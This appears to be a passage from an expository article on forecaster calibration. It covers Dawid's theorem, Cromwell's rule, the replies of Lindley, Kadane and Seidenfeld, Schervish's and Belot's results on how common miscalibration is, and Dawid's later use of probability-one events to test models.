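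The proof uses the disagreements themselves to select the test days. If the difference does not go to zero, there is some ε such that the forecasts differ by more than ε on infinitely many days. One of the forecasters must be the higher one on infinitely many of those days; say it is the one who issues f_i. Select the days on which f_i exceeds g_i by more than ε. A program can do this, because it can calculate both forecasts before the outcome is known. (It can calculate them only to finite accuracy, but a margin of error much smaller than ε makes no difference to the argument.)

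On the selected days, the average of the f_i is higher than the average of the g_i by more than ε. If both forecasters were calibrated, both averages would approach the proportion of those days on which it rained. They cannot do so while staying more than ε apart, so at least one forecaster is not calibrated.

For example, when the weather alternates, the Laplace forecaster gives rain a probability near 1/2 after a dry day, while the Markov forecaster gives it a probability near 1. The days after dry ones form a computable selection, and it rains on all of them, so the Laplace forecaster is not computably calibrated. Any other computable forecaster who is computably calibrated on this weather must come to agree with the Markov forecaster, whatever prior or method they use.

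The result gives no time by which agreement must begin, and two calibrated forecasters may differ widely over any finite period. The same way of dividing up the disagreements is also useful for finite data, and Roth and colleagues base a method for reconciling two models on it. Suppose two forecasters differ by more than 0.2 on 400 days out of 1,000. One of them must be higher on at least 200 of those days. On the days when that forecaster is higher, the two average forecasts are more than 0.2 apart, so at least one of them is more than 0.1 from the actual proportion of rainy days. A coherent forecaster with feedback expects a typical gap of at most about 0.035 over 200 selected days, so a gap of more than 0.1 would surprise whichever forecaster had it.

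Dawid calls such results instances of "Jeffreys's law", the principle that two forecasters who do well on the same events end up making similar forecasts. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 is an earlier instance. If two probability distributions give probability zero to exactly the same events, then with probability one under either distribution, their predictions about the whole future converge as data accumulate. Dawid's result concerns only the next day's forecast, but it doesn't require the two forecasters to agree at all about sequences that did not occur.

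Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, study the same idea with other measures of success and without assuming computability. Squared error is the easiest way to see why it works. Suppose that one forecaster says 0.5, another says 0.9, and it rains. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Someone who forecasts the midpoint, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. Whether or not it rains, the midpoint's squared error is below the average of the other two by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts, here 0.16/4 = 0.04. If the two keep disagreeing by more than some fixed amount, these advantages add up without limit, so the midpoint forecaster's lead over at least one of them is unbounded.

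Dawid proposed that the values on which calibrated forecasters agree, where such forecasters exist, could count as the correct objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes. These probabilities depend on the information available. Suppose that rain behaves like flips of a fair coin, but satellite images show each day's weather the evening before. A forecaster without the images says 1/2 every day, and a forecaster with them says 0 or 1. Each can be calibrated on every computable selection that uses only the information that forecaster has. The agreement result does not apply to this pair, because the selection rule that would reveal the first forecaster's miscalibration requires the images. As Dawid noted in 2004, someone can therefore believe the weather is fully determined and still accept 1/2 as the right probability given less information.

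## Miscalibration given probability zero: Dawid's reading and the replies

Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for Bayesians. In the abstract of the 1982 paper he promised to consider its "destructive implications for the theory of coherence", and he did so in the last two sections.

Every application of the theorem has the form Π(A) = 1, where A is the event that the forecaster will be calibrated in some respect. Dawid pointed out that few people's forecasts are well calibrated in practice, as far as anyone can judge from a finite record, although the experienced weather forecasters he had cited earlier were an exception. He added that no realistic forecaster would believe too strongly in their own calibration. He called it a paradox that coherence requires people to give probability one to something they are not really certain of.

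### Cromwell's rule

Bayes' rule can raise a small probability but never a probability of zero, because it multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, therefore proposed that if a quantity has only finitely many possible values, none of them should get probability zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

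The usual betting argument rules out only combinations of bets that are certain to lose, so it allows you to give probability zero to a possible event. Suppose you give probability zero to snow in Denver next July. You should then regard it as fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if it snows. You cannot gain from this and might lose a dollar, but you are still coherent because you are not certain to lose. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny argued in 1955 for a stricter principle that forbids such bets, and therefore forbids giving probability zero to any possible event.

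The stricter principle is unworkable for continuous quantities. A dart thrown at a board must land somewhere, but each exact point has probability zero. Dawid therefore exempted events that are logically possible but "ignorable", such as the dart hitting an exact point chosen in advance. Every other possible event should get a positive probability. He found this version of Cromwell's rule compelling.

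Miscalibration is not usually ignorable in this sense, yet a coherent forecaster with feedback must give it probability zero. This violates Dawid's version of Cromwell's rule, though it does not contradict ordinary coherence. Dawid was reluctant to accept any theory of coherence without such a rule, and the conflict made him less confident that coherence applies everywhere.

A forecaster who sets aside some probability for being wrong still gives miscalibration probability zero, because the theorem applies to any Π, however much doubt is built into it. Suppose a forecaster is 99 percent sure that a coin is fair and gives the other 1 percent to the possibility that it lands heads 80 percent of the time. The first forecast for heads is 0.503. If 80 percent of the flips do land heads, the forecast is about 0.60 after 20 flips and 0.79 after 40. The forecaster's doubt has made the forecasts about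 right by then, but miscalibration still has Π-probability zero.

Lindley went through a series of such improvements, starting with certainty that a coin is fair, then allowing an unknown constant chance, then using a Markov model. The Markov forecaster can handle alternation but not, for example, weather that repeats the pattern dry, wet, wet. After a wet day it gives rain a probability near 1/2, although the previous two days always determine whether it will rain. A model that uses the previous two days can learn this pattern but will fail on others.

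Lindley thought Cromwell's rule would have avoided these difficulties, because each forecaster had ruled out the possibilities that the next one allowed. He recommended using a simple model with probability near one but being prepared to abandon it if unexpected data made it less likely. Lindley wanted Cromwell's rule in addition to coherence, whereas Dawid thought the two conflicted. Each could be right about his own version of Cromwell's rule, because someone who uses Laplace's rule gives every finite weather record a positive probability, as Lindley's version requires, but gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which they are miscalibrated.

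Lindley saw Dawid's result before its publication and said the "catch" was that the probability in it is the Bayesian's own. He thought it desirable that every Bayesian be certain that the others will be calibrated too. This follows if they all have the same information and give probability zero to exactly the same events. A colleague's distribution then assigns probability zero to the forecaster's miscalibration because the forecaster's own distribution, Π, does.

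### Treating Π as a model on trial

Dawid compared the forecaster with a statistical system that produces probabilities, such as a medical diagnosis program tuned on past patients. People use such a system only while it seems to work, and they modify or discard it if its predictions clearly conflict with what happens. This causes no difficulty because nobody thought the system infallible.

Dawid argued that forecasters must treat their own Π in the same tentative way. If Π gives probability zero to an event that is not ignorable, and the event happens, the forecaster should become suspicious of Π and modify or replace it. Recalibration is one way to do this. Dawid acknowledged that the process is "intrinsically incoherent" and is not guaranteed to do better than a coherent one, even in calibration.

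Nobody observes an infinite record, so in practice Dawid proposed using an event with a probability near zero, such as poor calibration over a long period. For the Denver medians, the event might be that at least 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed them. He noted that this is close to classical hypothesis testing and that he saw no clear logical principles for applying it in detail. The statistician George Box had proposed a similar view in 1980, that scientists build a series of Bayesian models, test each one and replace it when it no longer seems to describe reality.

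Dawid wanted the forecaster to choose the event in advance, since any particular long record is very improbable. Lindley objected to Box's kind of test because a small probability means little without an alternative explanation. He imagined a scientist who models a sequence of zeros and ones as independent trials with a constant chance. In one case the ones fall in every odd place, and in another they fall in exactly the prime-numbered places. Both records are very improbable under the model. In the first case the scientist can think of a plausible alternative, but in the second there may be none, and the scientist can only conclude that something unusual has happened.

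A coherent forecaster can compare alternatives that Π already includes, as the forecaster with the possibly biased coin did. Dawid's proposal matters most when the forecaster had not thought of the right alternative or had ruled it out. Bayes' rule cannot then give that alternative positive probability, so the forecaster has to change Π some other way.

### Kadane and Seidenfeld

In his comment printed with Dawid's paper, Kadane did not criticize the theorem but disagreed with Dawid about what it meant. He stressed how little coherence requires. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but Kadane expected that something this person had given probability zero would soon happen.

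Kadane thought it unrealistic to assume that anyone could have a complete Π, but not unreasonable for someone who had one to be certain of calibration. He took this certainty to mean that they expect, in the infinitely far future, to have learned everything there is to learn about whether it will rain tomorrow, apart from some irreducible randomness.

He then asked which finite record should persuade such a person that they are miscalibrated. No finite record restricts the limiting proportion. If 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed their medians, and 4,920 of the next 9,900 do, the overall proportion is exactly one half. The complete Π also specifies in advance how the forecaster will respond to a record with 80 exceedances, so Kadane saw no obvious reason to change anything after seeing one.

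Real forecasters can reasonably doubt their calibration because they have only rough, partial versions of a Π and may doubt how well they have put these together. But if nobody can have a complete Π, the theorem describes an ideal that no one meets, which also restricts where the theory of coherence applies. Kadane's point about limits has less force against Dawid's practical proposal, which relies on events that are very improbable under Π but do not strictly contradict it.

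Seidenfeld, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), argued that when forecasters receive feedback, long-run calibration gives no ground for preferring one coherent opinion to another, because each coherent forecaster already assigns probability one to achieving it. Of the two temperature forecasters described earlier, one was certain that temperatures centre on 60 degrees and the other was willing to learn, but both were certain of being calibrated. Neither could choose between the two distributions in advance by asking which one they expected to be calibrated.

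After a few hundred days, though, an onlooker can see that only the second forecaster's medians fit the record. The onlooker can prefer that forecaster without contradicting Seidenfeld's argument.

Seidenfeld also warned that scoring people on calibration in the short run encourages them to misstate their beliefs. Suppose it has rained on 2 of the 10 days for which a forecaster announced 30 percent. If the forecaster is certain of rain tomorrow, announcing 30 percent again will bring that record to 3 days out of 11, or 27 percent, which is closer to 30 than the current 20 percent. Dawid also mentioned this kind of cheating, and replied that it may work to a limited extent but would not guarantee calibration on other admissible selections.

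### Could any forecaster be calibrated on every sequence?

At the end of the 1982 paper, Dawid noted that the conflict would disappear if some Π were "not even potentially miscalibrated". Such a Π would take account of its own calibration record and still be coherent. He doubted that one could exist but did not rule it out.

Oakes settled the question in 1985 by describing, for any given Π, random weather on which Π is miscalibrated. Belot describes an even simpler example without randomness, in which it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 1/2. This rule determines a particular sequence of weather for each forecaster.

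| Forecaster | Weather |
|---|---|
| Always says 1/2 | dry every day |
| Laplace's rule | dry, wet, dry, wet, ... |
| Markov forecaster | dry, dry, wet, then two dry and two wet days in turn |

The second row is the alternating weather from the previous section. The Markov forecaster predicts that weather almost perfectly, but has an adversary sequence of its own. (The third row assumes that this forecaster says 1/2 on the first day.)

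The adversary can make any forecaster miscalibrated. Every day with a forecast of at least 1/2 is dry, so the forecast is too high by at least 1/2, and every day with a lower forecast is wet, so the forecast is too low by more than 1/2. At least one of these groups contains infinitely many days, and on that group the average forecast always differs from the frequency of rain by at least 1/2.

A forecaster's method determines one adversary sequence in advance, and the actual weather might happen to match it without responding to the forecasts. Each day's outcome in this sequence is one to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2. The first n days therefore have a probability of at most (1/2)^n under Π, and the whole sequence has probability zero, as the theorem requires.

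The argument assumes the adversary knows the forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who picks each day's forecast partly at random can be almost sure of passing the ordinary calibration test whatever the weather, as long as each day's weather does not depend on that day's random pick.

### How common are the failures?

Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, not just one, even if the test uses only two groups of days, those with forecasts of at least 1/2 and those with forecasts below 1/2.

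The forecaster still fails if the weather follows the adversary's rule on every day except days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it can be either wet or dry. By any late date, one of the two groups contains at least half the days so far, and the exceptional days are too few to change the gap in that group much. There are uncountably many ways to choose the weather on the exceptional days, and each gives a different sequence on which the forecaster fails.

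Schervish also showed that there are uncountably many sequences on which no computable forecaster is calibrated. He concluded, as Belot quotes him, that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid accepted in 2004 that there may be no computably calibrated forecasts for a given sequence. In that case, his proposal to treat the values on which calibrated forecasters agree as objective probabilities yields no probabilities for that sequence.

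In 1985, Dawid replied to Schervish that an uncountable set can still be small. Any computable coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the set of sequences that defeat every computable forecaster. Dawid argued that such sequences must be sparse in that sense.

Belot replied using a topological notion of size. A set of weather sequences is nowhere dense if any finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and mathematicians often call a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set. Belot proved that for any forecaster, the sequences on which they are calibrated form a meagre set. Miscalibration is therefore typical for any given forecaster, and it is also typical for all computable forecasters to be miscalibrated on the same sequence.

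The proof uses a game in which two players build a weather sequence by taking turns to add a finite run of days. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants the forecaster to fail. A set of sequences is meagre exactly when the second player can always keep the final sequence out of it. Suppose the forecaster always says 1/2 and the first player starts with 1,000 days of alternating weather. The second player can add 1,000 dry days, which lowers the proportion of wet days to 25 percent. The first player can raise the proportion again with more wet days, but the second can then add an even longer dry spell. The gap between the forecast and the proportion of wet days returns to at least 1/4 infinitely often, so it does not converge to zero. Against other forecasters, the second player follows the adversary's rule for long enough to produce such a gap in one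 of the two groups.

Neither measure of size is neutral. Dawid's answer relies on the forecasters' own distributions, which Schervish's result had called into question. Belot's measure also makes many ordinary sequences rare. The same game shows that the sequences in which the proportion of wet days converges form a meagre set, even though fair coin flips produce such a sequence with probability one. So someone who expects stable weather frequencies has little reason to worry about what is typical in Belot's sense.

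Belot aimed his result at the view that rationality requires coherent probabilities, updated by conditioning. On that view, people must be certain that they will succeed even when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. He did not think the result was a problem for practical statisticians, since long-run calibration is remote from their questions.

Other philosophers have discussed Belot's parallel argument that Bayesians are too sure of converging to the truth. Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, because they can coherently be less than certain of converging. Francesca Zaffora Blando showed in *Pride and Probability* that convergence is topologically typical for several classes of learning problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which convergence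 is not typical.

### Probability one as a test

By 2004, Dawid had turned the certainty that troubled him in 1982 into a test of probability models. He combined de Finetti's view of probability as personal belief with Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must make predictions that observation could prove wrong. Under this test, a model is falsified if it gives probability one to an event specified in advance and the event does not happen. Dawid called such an event a Borel criterion, after the mathematician Émile Borel.

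For example, the fair-coin model gives probability one to the proportion of heads converging to 1/2. If the proportion converges to 0.6 or does not converge at all, the model has failed. For a general Π, Dawid proposed using computable calibration as the probability-one event. By the theorem, any such model fails if it is not computably calibrated, whether it came from someone's beliefs or from a scientific theory.

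The 1982 paper already contained a version of this idea. Dawid considered a forecaster who assumes a model with an unknown parameter, such as a constant chance of rain, and whose prior rules out no value of that parameter. Under mild conditions, if the true distribution is in the model, the forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated. If they are not, this therefore discredits the whole model. For instance, weather that alternates between rainy and dry days counts against every constant chance of rain, not only against a particular prior over those chances.

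On the 2004 view, only probabilities of zero and one have a direct connection with the world. No observation can falsify a single forecast of 30 percent, and even some complete models are impossible to tell apart. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip of a coin, and another gives it 0.5 + 0.4/i on flip i, which is 0.9 on the first flip, 0.7 on the second and 0.504 on the hundredth. The flips are independent under both models. The two models give probability zero to exactly the same events, so no Borel criterion can falsify one without the other. Dawid argued that this does not matter in practice, because their predictions become essentially identical as data accumulate.

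Dawid thought that people could go on tentatively using a model that passes the test, as he had recommended for Π in 1982, but not that passing makes the model true. He also admitted that a definitive test typically needs infinitely many observations, which he called a potentially serious difficulty and saw no way to avoid within his framework. Kadane's question about finite records therefore still applies. To reject a model after 100 days, someone has to use an event with a small but positive probability and decide how small is small enough.
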